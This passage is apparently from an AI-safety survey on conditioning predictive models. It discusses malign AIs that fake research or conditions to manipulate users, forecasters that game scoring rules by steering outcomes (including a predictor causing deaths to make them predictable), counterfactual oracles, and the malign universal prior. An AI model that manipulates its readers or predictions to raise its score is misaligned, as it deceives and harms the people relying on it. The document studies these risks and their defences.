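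Fine-tuning seems to matter here. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how uncertain models were about the next token while reading various texts. Fine-tuned models were more certain when reading their own writing than when reading another model's, and the gap grew from nothing in the smallest models to a clear difference at around 70 billion parameters. The base version of OLMo 3, another open model from the Allen Institute, showed essentially no gap until it was fine-tuned. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) cites an earlier experiment with a similar pattern, in which a chat version of Llama 3 recognised its own text but the base version did poorly. Part of the gap may arise because a model assigns high probability to its own word choices, which doesn't require any belief about who wrote them.

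These results reduce the worry that a base model will recognise its own output, but the danger in this case requires only that it infer that some AI wrote the text. Recognising the style of a news article is also a different skill from deciding that a research result is too good for a human. Hubinger and colleagues list a more direct test among their open questions, which is to show a model an expert and an amateur demonstration of the same task and measure how often it attributes each to an AI.

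### Disasters that delay AI, and the floor beneath them

The main remedy is to condition on events that make advanced AI less likely. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a natural disaster that destroys chip factories, a breakdown in international relations that damages supply chains, a collapse in AI investment or a catastrophic solar flare. Their most extreme example is a nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough alignment researchers alive to continue their work for a long time without anyone building an AI. Such events are suitable, even if undesirable, as long as the model assigns them a reasonable probability and they would slow AI development a great deal.

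A disaster can prevent a malign AI from arising later, but it can't remove one that already exists. If that AI is capable enough, it could fake the news of the disaster, the years of research and the final paper. The risk therefore can't fall below the probability that such an AI already exists, whatever the user conditions on.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that, in the model's view:

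- people solve the alignment problem with probability 1%;
- a malign AI arises later and fakes a solution with probability 1%;
- a malign AI exists already, and fakes whatever the user conditions on, with probability 0.001%.

In 100 million imagined futures, people write the solution in 1,000,000, a later AI fakes it in another 1,000,000, and an existing AI fakes it in 1,000. The author is malign in 1,001,000 of these 2,001,000 cases, or about 50%.

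Now suppose we add a disaster that has a probability of 1%, makes a later malign AI a hundred times less likely and, for simplicity, doesn't change people's chances of solving the problem. The disaster happens and people still solve the problem in 10,000 versions, which is 1% of the original 1,000,000. The count for the later AI falls from 1,000,000 to 100, because the disaster is rare (a factor of 100) and also holds AI back (another factor of 100). The existing AI fakes the disaster too, so its count stays at 1,000. The malign share is therefore 1,100 out of 11,100, or about 10%.

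A disaster with a probability of 0.01% and the same effect on AI makes a malign author more likely. People now account for only 100 cases and the later AI for 1, but the existing AI still accounts for 1,000, so the author is malign in 1,001 of 1,101 cases.

| Condition | People | Later malign AI | Existing malign AI | Malign share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A solution | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
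| A solution after a disaster of probability 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| A solution after a disaster of probability 0.01% | 100 | 1 | 1,000 | 91% |

In this example, a disaster with a probability of about 0.1% would leave the risk at its original 50%. The best condition is therefore a fairly common event that slows AI a lot. It also has to leave the researchers able to work, because if the 1% disaster halved their chance of success, the malign share would be 18% instead of 10%.

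The general rule follows from Bayes' theorem. If a condition has probability x in a world without a manipulative AI, and such an AI would always fake it, then observing the condition multiplies the odds that the AI exists by 1/x. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that we should expect the model to predict a manipulative AI's output once the condition is less probable than such an AI already existing. In the table, the disaster and the human solution have a joint probability of 0.01% in the second row, which is above the floor of 0.001%, and 0.0001% in the third row, which is below it.

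The danger of conditioning on an event depends on the probability the model assigns to it, which may differ from people's estimates. If people think nuclear war is fairly likely, but a model that predicts international politics better than they do assigns it almost no chance, conditioning on war is far more dangerous than they realise. Users could check the model's probabilities for future events first, but Hubinger and colleagues expect this to be much harder for alternative versions of the present. They also warn that by the time anyone has a predictor this capable, uncertainty alone about what other AI laboratories have built could make the floor quite high. The chance that the model's data come from a simulation adds a second floor, which a later case covers.

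The weakest assumption is that the AI can fake any condition, which Jermyn questioned in a comment under the strategy post. If the AI must guess what users will condition on, and guesses right with probability p, the odds are multiplied by p/x instead of 1/x. Users could lower p by choosing at random among ten conditions that work equally well.

Lucassen replied that random choice gains nothing, at least in simple cases. Suppose four mutually exclusive events would each help, and each has a probability of 1/8. If users choose one at random, an AI that also picks one has a 1/4 chance of matching their choice. That is twice the event's 1/8 probability, so the odds of manipulation double. Conditioning on "one of these four happens", which has a probability of 1/2, also doubles them. Jermyn accepted this and concluded that users should choose the least specific condition that works. Lucassen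 wanted a proper proof before giving up on randomness.

His reply leaves open whether an AI could anticipate users' plans. Hubinger and colleagues later wrote that this assumption is clearly not fully true, which helps the user. If the existing AI in the example matched the condition only one time in ten, the third row's malign share would fall from 91% to about 50%, which would lower the floor but not remove it.

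### Changing the request instead of the world

Another option is to accept that a malign AI may be the author and demand an output that can't do harm, most obviously a machine-checkable proof. A small program can verify each step of the proof, so the user doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this will get far, because people know how to formally verify almost nothing they want from a powerful AI. A checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but people still have to decide whether the theorem means that a real AI system is safe. The checker may also have flaws, and a person who reads the proof is exposed to whatever else its author put in it. The approach looks much better for pure mathematics than for alignment, because a correct proof of the stated theorem is most of what the user wants in mathematics.

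Users could also accept that an AI might write the research and try to make that AI benign. They might condition on every major laboratory building AI by a method that seems relatively safe, such as emulating human brains. This requires knowing of such a method, and anyone who knew one could use it directly. Conditioning might still help by adding things the real world lacks, such as better cooperation between laboratories or more thorough testing. Users could also condition on news reports that some technique had worked, without describing it in detail. The reports would raise the probability the model assigns to the technique working, unless it had assigned no chance of that, in which case it would treat the reports as mistaken or deceptive. Hubinger and colleagues think the approach works best as a backstop for users who try to exclude AI altogether, who can add the condition that any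 AI built would use the safer method.

*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* considers adding conditions that directly target deceptive authors, such as people in the predicted world routinely inspecting minds for deception. Each addition lowers the whole condition's probability, bringing it closer to the floor.

A more modest request is to ask the model what to condition on. People are more likely to make progress on that question than to solve alignment, so a human is a more plausible author of the answer. The user still needs a reason to trust the answer, and the predicted researchers might conclude that no safe condition exists. In that case, a careful laboratory that had used its lead over competitors to build the predictor would have wasted that lead. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want people to work on the question now. They add that progress today raises the probability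 the model assigns to people succeeding later.

Developers can also remove AI-written or recent text from the training data, which is the subject of a later case.

### Many short runs

A prediction that covers a short period leaves less time for a malign AI to arise, but also less time for research. Hubinger and colleagues therefore consider splitting a problem into parts and giving each to a separate run. This works only if the parts can be done in parallel, and some research can't be split that way because each idea depends on the one before.

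The risk also accumulates across runs. If each run has an independent 1% chance of a malign author, the chance that at least one of 100 runs has one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

The runs may not be independent, though. If the model predicts with confidence whether malign AIs would write this kind of research, and only the users are uncertain, then either all the runs have a malign author or none do, and more runs add no risk beyond the first. If the model's prediction is itself uncertain, the risk accumulates as before. Taking a majority vote over similar runs could outweigh an occasional malign answer, but only if producing or reading that answer isn't already catastrophic.

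Splitting a problem can lower the chance of success even without this accumulation. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* gives formulas for a plan with an easy step, which has a 90% chance of working, and a hard step, which has a 10% chance. Suppose a prediction with no special condition also has a 90% chance of being free of a manipulative AI. Asking for both steps in one prediction then succeeds 45% of the time, and asking for them in two separate predictions succeeds 42% of the time. Doing the easy step in reality and asking only for the hard one succeeds 43% of the time. The differences are small, but they count against having people do as much as possible themselves and ask the model only for the rest. The formulas assume that the steps are independent and that nobody runs out of time.

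Feeding results back in to get around the short period makes the prompt less likely with each round. In each round, we would ask for a year of research and add it to the next prompt as if it existed today, but a year of research is much less likely to appear overnight than over a year. If each round has a 1% chance of happening naturally, two rounds have a 0.01% chance and three have a 0.0001% chance. In the earlier example, the probability that an existing AI faked everything stays at 0.001%, so the third round would fall below that floor.

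The model might eventually infer, correctly, that a predictor like itself wrote the research. Hubinger and colleagues consider this dangerous too, because the predictor the model rates most likely may not be safe. Training the model on its own answers would be worse, since its data would then actually contain AI text. If any version began to predict a malign AI, every later version could do the same.

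### Asking for no more than the model can do

A user can also avoid the danger by asking for less. Once a model is working at the limit of its ability, asking for more impressive work makes it more likely to predict an AI author but doesn't improve the output. Requests should therefore match the model's ability exactly, a point Hubinger and colleagues call the capability elicitation frontier. By this standard, "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" is a bad prompt for any model that couldn't write one, even if the prompt brings out the model's best work.

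They suggest finding the frontier by listing conditions from most to least likely, trying them in order and stopping when the results no longer improve. This seems practical for a task with a clear score, such as solving programming problems, but for alignment research somebody has to judge whether the tenth answer is better than the ninth. A malign author would try to make its answer look better, so the user might continue just when they should stop. Testing the conditions first on tasks with known answers would help, provided the model's limit on those tasks resembles its limit on research.

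At its most cautious, this remedy restricts the model to what an ordinary person would probably write. Hubinger and colleagues hope the other remedies can extend the safe region towards the max-human ceiling. That extension is valuable only if some work between the two levels would make later AI safer and people couldn't do that work in time themselves.

### Is the method safe only when it isn't needed?

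Hubinger and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own proposal. Predicting the future is safe only if malign AIs are unlikely to exist in it, and in that case the world was probably going to be safe anyway. Without some remedy, conditioning would therefore do nothing to reduce the overall risk.

Their reply is that a condition selects a future that is better than the one people expect. The strategy post works out when this helps. Let n be the probability that a prediction with no special condition contains no manipulative AI, and let c be the probability that a plan succeeds in a world without one. Carrying out the plan works with probability c. Predicting a world in which it succeeded gives a safe answer with probability

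nc / (nc + 1 − n)

If n is 90% and c is 10%, carrying out the plan works 10% of the time and the prediction is safe 47% of the time. If n falls to 40%, the prediction is safe only about 6% of the time, and people would do better to carry out the plan. Rearranging the formula shows that prediction is the better choice when n is greater than 1 / (2 − c). This threshold rises from just over 50% for a plan with little chance of success to about 91% for a plan with a 90% chance, so prediction is most useful to people whose own plans are unlikely to work.

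The strategy post also sets a lower limit on how probable a condition should be. The limit is the odds that a manipulative AI exists multiplied by the odds of success by some other method. With the 0.001% floor from the earlier example and a 10% chance of success by other means, the limit is about one in 900,000. A prediction based on a condition that improbable has only a 10% chance of being safe, so it is no better than the alternative. The post advises staying well above the limit, since approaching it safely would take extraordinary confidence in one's estimates.

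A second part of the reply is that the predicted researchers only have to write the solution down. Survivors of a nuclear war might be unable to use their discovery, but people in the real world could read it and use it. This only helps with things that can be written down. The real world wouldn't gain a political agreement reached in the predicted world, or any skill that its researchers never put into words.

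The reply shows that conditioning can sometimes reduce the risk, but the 47% is an upper limit because it assumes that a safe prediction always contains a correct solution. The formula also leaves out malign AIs that arise during the predicted period, so users would still need to condition on a disaster or a short time span. And n is the model's estimate, which will probably fall as AI systems become more powerful and a growing number of secretive laboratories might have built a malign one. A predictor good enough to write years of research is likely to arrive when n is already falling, but waiting for better evidence about n risks acting too late. The method is therefore useful only if very capable predictors arrive before the model has much reason to suspect that a malign AI already exists.

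## Forecasting a share price when traders read the forecast

A predictive model can do harm even in a world without a malign AI, because people read its forecasts and act on them. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model trained on past share prices and news articles. Investors ask it for the price of a share a year from now and trade on the answer. If it forecasts a fall, they sell, which lowers the price. If it had forecast a rise, they might have bought, and that forecast could have come true as well.

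*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a research survey, calls a prediction performative when making it can change the outcome being predicted. That change can make the prediction either right or wrong. In Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", the makers of a general-purpose prediction machine begin to suspect that its predictions are self-fulfilling.

### Why false certainty scores best

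Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p that the share will fall, and f(p) is the true probability once traders have read the announcement. Take

f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

If the announced chance of the share falling is 0%, the actual chance is 10%, and if the announced chance is 100%, the actual chance is 90%. A forecast p is a fixed point if it is still correct after people react to it, so that p = f(p), where f(p) is the actual chance of a fall after p is announced. The only fixed point here is 50%.

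Now score the forecaster by squared error. The loss is (1 − p)² if the share falls and p² if it doesn't, so the expected loss is

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p²

At the fixed point the loss is 0.25, the highest for any announcement. The lowest loss is 0.1, at p = 0 and p = 1. We can see why by splitting the loss into (p − f(p))², which measures how far the announcement is from the truth, and f(p)(1 − f(p)), which measures how unpredictable the share is.

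| Announced chance of a fall | True chance | Loss from inaccuracy | Loss from unpredictability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.0100 | 0.0900 | 0.1000 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.0025 | 0.2100 | 0.2125 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.0025 | 0.2100 | 0.2125 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.0100 | 0.0900 | 0.1000 |

A predictor that minimises its expected loss will therefore forecast either a 100% or a 0% chance that the share falls. The first forecast raises the chance of a fall from 50% to 90%, and the second lowers it to 10%, so each is wrong by ten percentage points. Both get the same expected score, but shareholders would prefer the second.

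When the forecast has less influence on the outcome, minimizing loss distorts the forecast less. If the true chance after announcing p is f(p) = 0.56 + 0.2p, the honest forecast is 70%, but announcing about 77% gives the lowest loss, and the true chance is then about 71%.

Under any proper scoring rule, forecasters can expect better scores when outcomes are more certain, so a forecaster whose readers react to its forecasts can improve its score by making the world more predictable. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a very capable predictor might go as far as causing people's deaths, because dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

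People presumably wouldn't carry out a plan that they expected to end in disaster, so the predictor is limited to futures that look good to its readers. But readers are poor judges of what a distant future would be like, and some forecasts of bad outcomes would come true anyway. For example, an investor who hears that a share will fall is better off selling, even if all the investors would prefer that nobody sold.

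### Would a model use its influence?

The calculation assumes that the predictor compares possible forecasts by their effects as well as their accuracy. Training on past data doesn't determine whether a model will do this. The model's forecasts never affected the prices in its data, so accounting for its own influence could not have improved its score. But the data also contain no case in which its forecast would have been expected to move the price but didn't, so training never penalised the model for expecting to have influence. Hubinger and colleagues therefore treat this as a question of how the model generalises.

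Today's specialised forecasters mostly learn this way. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a language model by reinforcement learning on more than 2,100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, rewarding it according to its Brier score. All the questions had already been resolved, so no forecast could change an answer. If developers used the same reward on open questions and published each forecast before the outcome, training could favour forecasts that influenced the outcome.

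Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists other routes to the same behaviour. A model might search through possible predictions and pick the one with the best expected score. Companies might keep the forecasters with the best records, including some that did well by influencing the outcomes they forecast. A model trained only on historical data might also start influencing outcomes once it learned that it could.

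Hudson and Treutlein, posting as Rubi and Johannes, argue in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that honest reporting is the more likely result. A model has to estimate the probabilities in either case, and maximising a score takes extra calculations that gain nothing in training. Suppose announcing 80% would make the probability 80%, and announcing 30% would make it 30%. A score-maximiser would choose 80%, because the outcome is then more certain, while a model that only reports its estimates would not favour either. The argument is a reason to expect honesty from ordinary pre-training, but it is weaker for a model that already searches over its outputs to get a high score.

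*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* suggests that a model with only a rough picture of what it is could still make self-fulfilling predictions if it believes that extremely accurate predictors exist.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether language models exploit this kind of influence. The evidence consists of proofs and simulations with small networks. These show what certain objectives reward, but not what current models have learned.

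### What a better scoring rule can achieve

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish two things a developer might want from a model whose predictions affect its data. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is scored on the data that its own use produces. The two are the same when predictions don't affect the data, but otherwise they can differ. In the share example, the stable forecast is 50% and the optimal ones are 0% and 100%.

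Repeated retraining can lead to a stable forecast. Suppose the forecaster announces a 90% chance that the share price will fall, observes how often prices fall after such an announcement, and announces that frequency next time. Its announcements go from 90% to 82% to 75.6% and continue towards 50%. Each update treats the results of the last announcement as fixed, so the forecaster never learns to move the market in its favour.

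Whether developers should want the stable forecast depends on what the loss measures. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, observe that stable models can be far from optimal and develop methods for minimising the loss directly. Minimising it directly makes sense if the loss includes everything the user cares about, but if it measures only predictive accuracy, as in the share example, these methods would find the false certainties.

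A good track record can't reveal this kind of influence. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that a predictor is stable if the data it produces can't show that it is suboptimal, and asks whether predictors that shape outcomes and still look accurate are valuable.

The difficulty is clearest when there are several fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts a run on a bank. Readers react according to

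f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. If the newspaper published any one of them before many such episodes, the frequency of runs would match the forecast. Under squared error, though, the best announcement is that a run is certain, which makes the true chance 94.6% and the expected loss 0.054. The honest 10% forecast would probably be followed by a quiet year, but its expected loss is higher, at 0.09, so the scoring rule favours the announcement that makes a bank run likely.

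Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether a different proper scoring rule could prevent this. They assumed an expert who knows exactly how the world reacts to each forecast and maximises its expected score. For every strictly proper rule, and every fixed point that gives each outcome a nonzero probability, they constructed a reaction under which that fixed point is the only honest forecast but a dishonest one scores higher. They also proved that if the reaction is smooth and drawn at random from a sufficiently spread-out distribution, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of 0% or 100%.

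However, the possible dishonesty is limited. For a yes-or-no question scored by squared error, the announced probability can be wrong by at most half of f's steepest slope, so if the steepest slope is 0.2, the error is at most ten percentage points. The bound does not constrain how good or bad the resulting world is.

For questions with two outcomes, developers who know an upper limit on the slope can make the error as small as they like by using a scoring rule whose stakes vary exponentially with the announced probability. The expert might then have millions of dollars at stake near a probability of two-thirds but only a few cents near one-half, and a model trained with that rule might be much worse at judging probabilities near one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule that achieves this accuracy has the same drawback. If there are several fixed points, the expert still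 prefers either the highest or the lowest.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecast has only a weak influence on the outcome, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to that influence. The case of three or more outcomes is more relevant to language models, which choose among many thousands of tokens at each step and among far more possible documents.

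Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five outcomes. They generated 1,000 random linear reactions to a forecast and looked for the forecast that would score best under squared error for each. The search gave a result within the time limit for 948 of them. The average Euclidean distance between the announced and the true probabilities was 0.10. These random reactions are not estimates of how people respond to forecasts, so the result shows only that substantial errors aren't limited to unusual examples.

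They suggest changing what the model optimises instead of how developers score it. If training holds the true probabilities fixed while it adjusts the forecast, as in the retraining example, the result under suitable conditions is a fixed point. Which fixed point it is depends on accidents such as the starting forecast, not on which makes the world easiest to predict. The bank could still end up with the 90% forecast, but training would not favour it.

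### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

An oracle, in the AI safety literature, is a system that answers questions and does nothing else. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed one that has no reason to manipulate its readers, even if it is superintelligent and wants to escape. After the oracle answers, a random process occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automated system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer. In all other cases, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. Its reward is therefore

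R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 otherwise, and S(F, o) is a proper score for answer o when the outcome is F. Only hidden answers earn anything, so the best answer is the expected outcome given that nobody reads it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by drawing the causes and effects as a diagram. The actual world has no path to the oracle's reward, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing it.

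Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became the sum of 70% of what it would otherwise have been and 60% of the forecast. A company that would otherwise have earned 6 earned 7.8 when people read a forecast of 6. The network learned to predict what would happen without readers, so its error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

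The main objection to the design is that its users do read the answers. If the share would have a 30% chance of falling without a forecast, the oracle announces 30%, and traders' reactions raise the true chance to 34% under the earlier reaction function. The error is small here, but it could be large if the forecast caused panic.

The mismatch is an advantage when the forecast is a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prove false because someone acted on them. An engineer, for example, needs to know that a dam will fail if nobody reads the forecast.

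Training is slow because the oracle learns only from hidden answers. If the process hides 1% of them, the oracle learns nothing from the other 99%. Developers also have to arrange for the outcome to occur without the answer. For example, an oracle asked whether a medical treatment works can learn only if people test the treatment without seeing its answer. Developers also must not ask a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is hidden. If the first oracle expects them to, its best answer depends on how people will react to the second one's. Rubi and Johannes doubt that operators would show such restraint, since operators would presumably want an answer every time.

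With a language model, users could try to get the same effect by conditioning on a world in which people ignore its output. Hubinger and colleagues are generally pessimistic about this. People are unlikely to ignore a powerful predictor, so the model might infer that a deceptive AI has taken over. It would be better to condition on people having promised to let a random number generator decide whether they read the output, and on the result being that they should not. But the model might still infer that something may have tampered with the generator.

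*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes an AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals, also suggests asking the AI what would happen if its answer had no effect. If that scenario contradicts the training data, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer could look valid. As a safeguard, the paper proposes that a second copy of the AI judge whether showing people the first copy's answer would cause harm. The second copy does not change the answer.

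### Predictors blind to consequences

A more direct remedy is a predictor that ignores the effects of its predictions when it chooses them, which Rubi and Johannes call consequence-blindness. Such a predictor treats the rest of the world as constant, so it won't choose a forecast in order to move the market and improve its score.

Predicting an imaginary world doesn't guarantee that a model is consequence-blind. A person asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman may choose the answer that impresses their friends, even though the question is about fiction. Similarly, a model could predict a world where no one reads its forecast and still choose its answer for the effect on real readers.

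It is less obvious what a consequence-blind predictor should announce about the share. It might accurately model a forecasting system identical to itself without recognising the connection, and could still end up at a fixed point. It might instead assume that traders will read a standard guess in place of its own forecast. If the guess was 40%, it would output 42%, because that is the true chance after traders read a forecast of 40%. The second method always gives a single answer, but someone has to choose the guess.

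Nobody knows how to train for this property reliably. Rubi and Johannes list several channels of influence that a predictor would have to ignore:

- A forecast can change its own outcome.
- It can change which questions people ask next. A predictor that wanted to minimise its total error over time might discourage hard questions, or all questions.
- It can be evidence about the forecasts of similar models. A predictor that reasons about this might make a worse forecast now because its copies, reasoning alike, would return the favour.

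One commenter on their post thought predictors would obviously consider only the current question by default. One author replied that this was more likely than not under the training they described, but that nothing in the training pushed towards it and nobody could yet guarantee it or test for it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) restricts how developers train the predictor. They may not reward it for real-world effects or choose between saved versions by measuring their errors after release. Developers could easily break the second rule by accident, because they normally keep whichever version has the best record. The predictor can still forecast what its own outputs would cause, as long as training never selects it for causing those effects.

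If there are several fixed points, a separate program chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. If there are none, it can choose a forecast that is nearly one. For the bank, the criteria would presumably select 10%. Although people can audit the criteria, using them still means choosing what should happen to the bank. Rubi and Johannes had wanted to avoid such choices, because selecting the prediction that is best for humanity raises the same problem as giving an AI good goals. The problem is much smaller when choosing between three numbers than between long documents that would change the world in different ways.

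### Forecasts for each possible response

Users can also ask for a separate forecast for each action they might take. A fund manager might ask how likely the share is to fall if the fund sells, and how likely if it holds. If forecasts affect the price only through the fund's decision, fixing the decision in each forecast removes that effect.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* makes this condition precise by calling a target forecast-invariant if, once the response is fixed, its probability doesn't depend on the forecast. The paper's example is a forecast of Covid-19 cases given that the government does or doesn't introduce social distancing. If the published forecast also frightens people into staying at home, the forecaster can still influence the number of cases even when the government's decision is fixed. The fund manager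 has the same problem if other traders read the forecast.

Even when the condition holds, asking about each response gives the predictor a new way to raise its score by giving false forecasts. Hudson takes an example from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm. A user wants a good outcome, which has a 50% chance under action A and a 25% chance under action B. The user will take whichever action is forecast to have the better chance, and the predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

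If the predictor is honest, the user chooses A and the predictor's expected score is about −0.69. If it falsely reports that A has only a 20% chance of success, the user chooses B, so the lie about A is never tested. The predictor's expected score then rises to about −0.56, because it is scored only on B, which it forecast honestly and which is more predictable than A. Othman and Sandholm proved that, with a single predictor, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can ensure that the user always finds the best action.

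Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and score each one by how much it beats the others' average. Suppose both give the false forecast about A. The user chooses B, and both score zero because their forecasts match. If one switches to the true forecast, the user chooses A, because the user believes the more favourable forecast for each action. The accurate predictor's raw score is −0.69 and the other's is −0.92, so the accurate one gains 0.22 and the other loses the same amount. The false forecast therefore can't last if each predictor adjusts to improve its score against the other. Neither predictor gains by moving the user to a more predictable action, because both raw scores would rise equally and cancel.

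Hudson proved that in every equilibrium under this kind of scoring, the user takes the best action and all the predictors are honest about it. He also proved that any symmetric scheme with this property must be zero-sum, and concludes from this that such honesty is very unlikely to arise by accident. A user with many possible actions can find the best one by repeatedly splitting the list in half, so about ten comparisons are enough for 1,000 actions.

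The proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. The predictors also have only a weak incentive to be honest about actions the user doesn't take, although a user willing to choose partly at random can strengthen it.

Hudson tested the scheme on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. He deliberately let training reward each network for its influence on the user's choice. Networks trained alone became the most accurate about the actions users chose. But their accuracy across all actions rose and then dropped sharply, and the users' results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy across all actions and the users' results both kept improving.

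In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Zero-sum training between two slightly different versions of a network removed the behaviour faster and more completely than taking away the reward for influence. He suspects this was because the users tried a wider range of actions. He says the next step is to run tests in more complex environments, especially with real data.

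Identical predictors might undermine the scheme, because two copies of a model that always give the same answer both score zero, whether the answer is true or false. Hudson's training method avoids this by treating the other copy's forecast as fixed. But a model that reasoned about its copy, and expected it to give the same answer, would have no incentive either to be honest or to lie, so some other aim could decide its forecast.

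### How other AIs restore the loop

A predictor that ignores its own influence still has to predict the influence of other predictors. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle makes its forecast as if nobody will read it, but has to account for people reading the other's.

If one oracle announces q, the other's best forecast is p = f(q), and the first then has to predict the effect of p. Their answers are consistent only when p = f(q) and q = f(p). In the share example, this happens only when both announce 50%. In the bank example, both could settle on 10%, 60% or 90%. Together the oracles search for a forecast that confirms itself, even though neither chooses its forecast in order to influence anything.

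A single oracle can create the same loop. If it assumes that it doesn't exist, it may predict that people with an important question will build another oracle, and it then has to predict that oracle's answer. A commenter suggested assuming instead that nobody can ever read any oracle's predictions. Another objected that when one oracle gives no answer, people build another that does, so the assumption has to cover every oracle, and nobody has a training method for that.

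This is why Hubinger and colleagues conclude that users probably have to condition on a world with no powerful AI, whereas a world without malign AI was enough to avoid the previous danger. Asking only about the past also helps, because a forecast can't change what has already happened.

Ordinary forecasting can't use either remedy, since people want to know about the real future, which includes other AI forecasters. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that two commercial systems, FutureSearch and Preseen, answered the same long-range question with 7% and 8.8%. Preseen's makers also claim to have multiplied their starting money by 100,000 on Kalshi, a prediction market. The answers may be similar simply because both systems are good. But a forecaster that predicts that its competitors will agree with it, and that some of them will trade on their forecasts, has reason to account for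 their combined effect on the market.

Competition can also weaken that effect. In a model of a prediction market, Oesterheld and colleagues found that prices settle close to a fixed point if each trader has a small weight. Many independent forecasters would meet this condition, but a thousand funds using the same model might not, because its forecast would move all their money at once.

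## A predictor that believes its data come from a simulation

A predictor also has to infer which world its data come from. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a very capable predictor might conclude that its data come from a computer simulation run by someone who wants to influence its predictions. They call this anthropic capture, after "anthropic" reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that an observer is in a particular position.

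Suppose a future AI runs many simulations of today's world, each with a copy of today's predictor that has so far received the same data as the real one. The predictor can't tell whether it is the real one or a copy. From tomorrow on, the AI chooses the simulated data. If the predictor thinks there is a 20% chance that it is in one of these simulations, and all of them would next show a certain AI design succeeding, it has to give that success a probability of at least 20%. If the chance is 99%, the AI's choices almost entirely determine the predictions, and people in the real world might act on them and build the design. This could happen even if the AI never exists, as long as the predictor expects that such an AI would run the simulations.

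### One camera or every possible camera

Whether this can happen depends on what the model treats as its "camera". The proposal calls for a predictor whose camera is a definite physical process. It may be unsure about the details of that process, but it considers only processes that physically exist in today's world. A simulated copy of that process is a different camera, so what the copy shows doesn't affect the prediction, even if the model is certain that such copies exist.

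A general inductor, by contrast, considers every process that could have produced its data so far, including simulations, and averages their predictions, weighted by how likely each process is. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that this kind of predictor is simpler, because a model with a fixed camera needs extra information to rule out simulations.

Solomonoff induction is a general inductor taken to its mathematical limit. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes it as a theoretical ideal for predicting sequences that a computable process generated. Every computer program counts as a hypothesis about the data, and shorter programs start with more weight. If ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, the weight of a sequence x is

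M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summing over every program p whose output begins with x

The probability that the next bit is 1 is then M(x1) / M(x), where x1 is the sequence with a 1 added.

Suppose the data so far are 0101 and only two programs fit them. A 10-bit program repeats 01 forever, and a 16-bit program prints 0101 and then only 1s. The shorter program gets 2^6 = 64 times the weight, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is 64/65, or about 98%. If the next bit is 1, the shorter program no longer fits the data. No real computer can carry out the full calculation, because it covers infinitely many programs, some of which never finish.

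### Christiano's argument about the universal prior

The universal prior is the set of weights that programs have before any data arrive. Paul Christiano argued that this prior is malign, meaning that agents with their own aims would control some of its predictions. Xu (2020) set out the argument at length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

Solomonoff induction penalises programs for their length but not their running time, so a short program that simulates an entire universe is a simple hypothesis. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. He estimates that about 16 bytes could specify the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a way of reading the output from one cell. This estimate relies on a guess that a 64-cell pattern would be enough, so he allows a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

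Intelligent beings in such a universe could discover that its laws are simple and infer that anyone elsewhere who used Solomonoff induction would give some weight to the program containing them. If they cared about other universes, they could find the places that a program would most likely read as its output, and write a message there. They would begin the message with an exact copy of some other world's data, which would make their program a good hypothesis for a predictor in that world. When an important decision came up, they would replace the copied data with whatever prediction served their aims.

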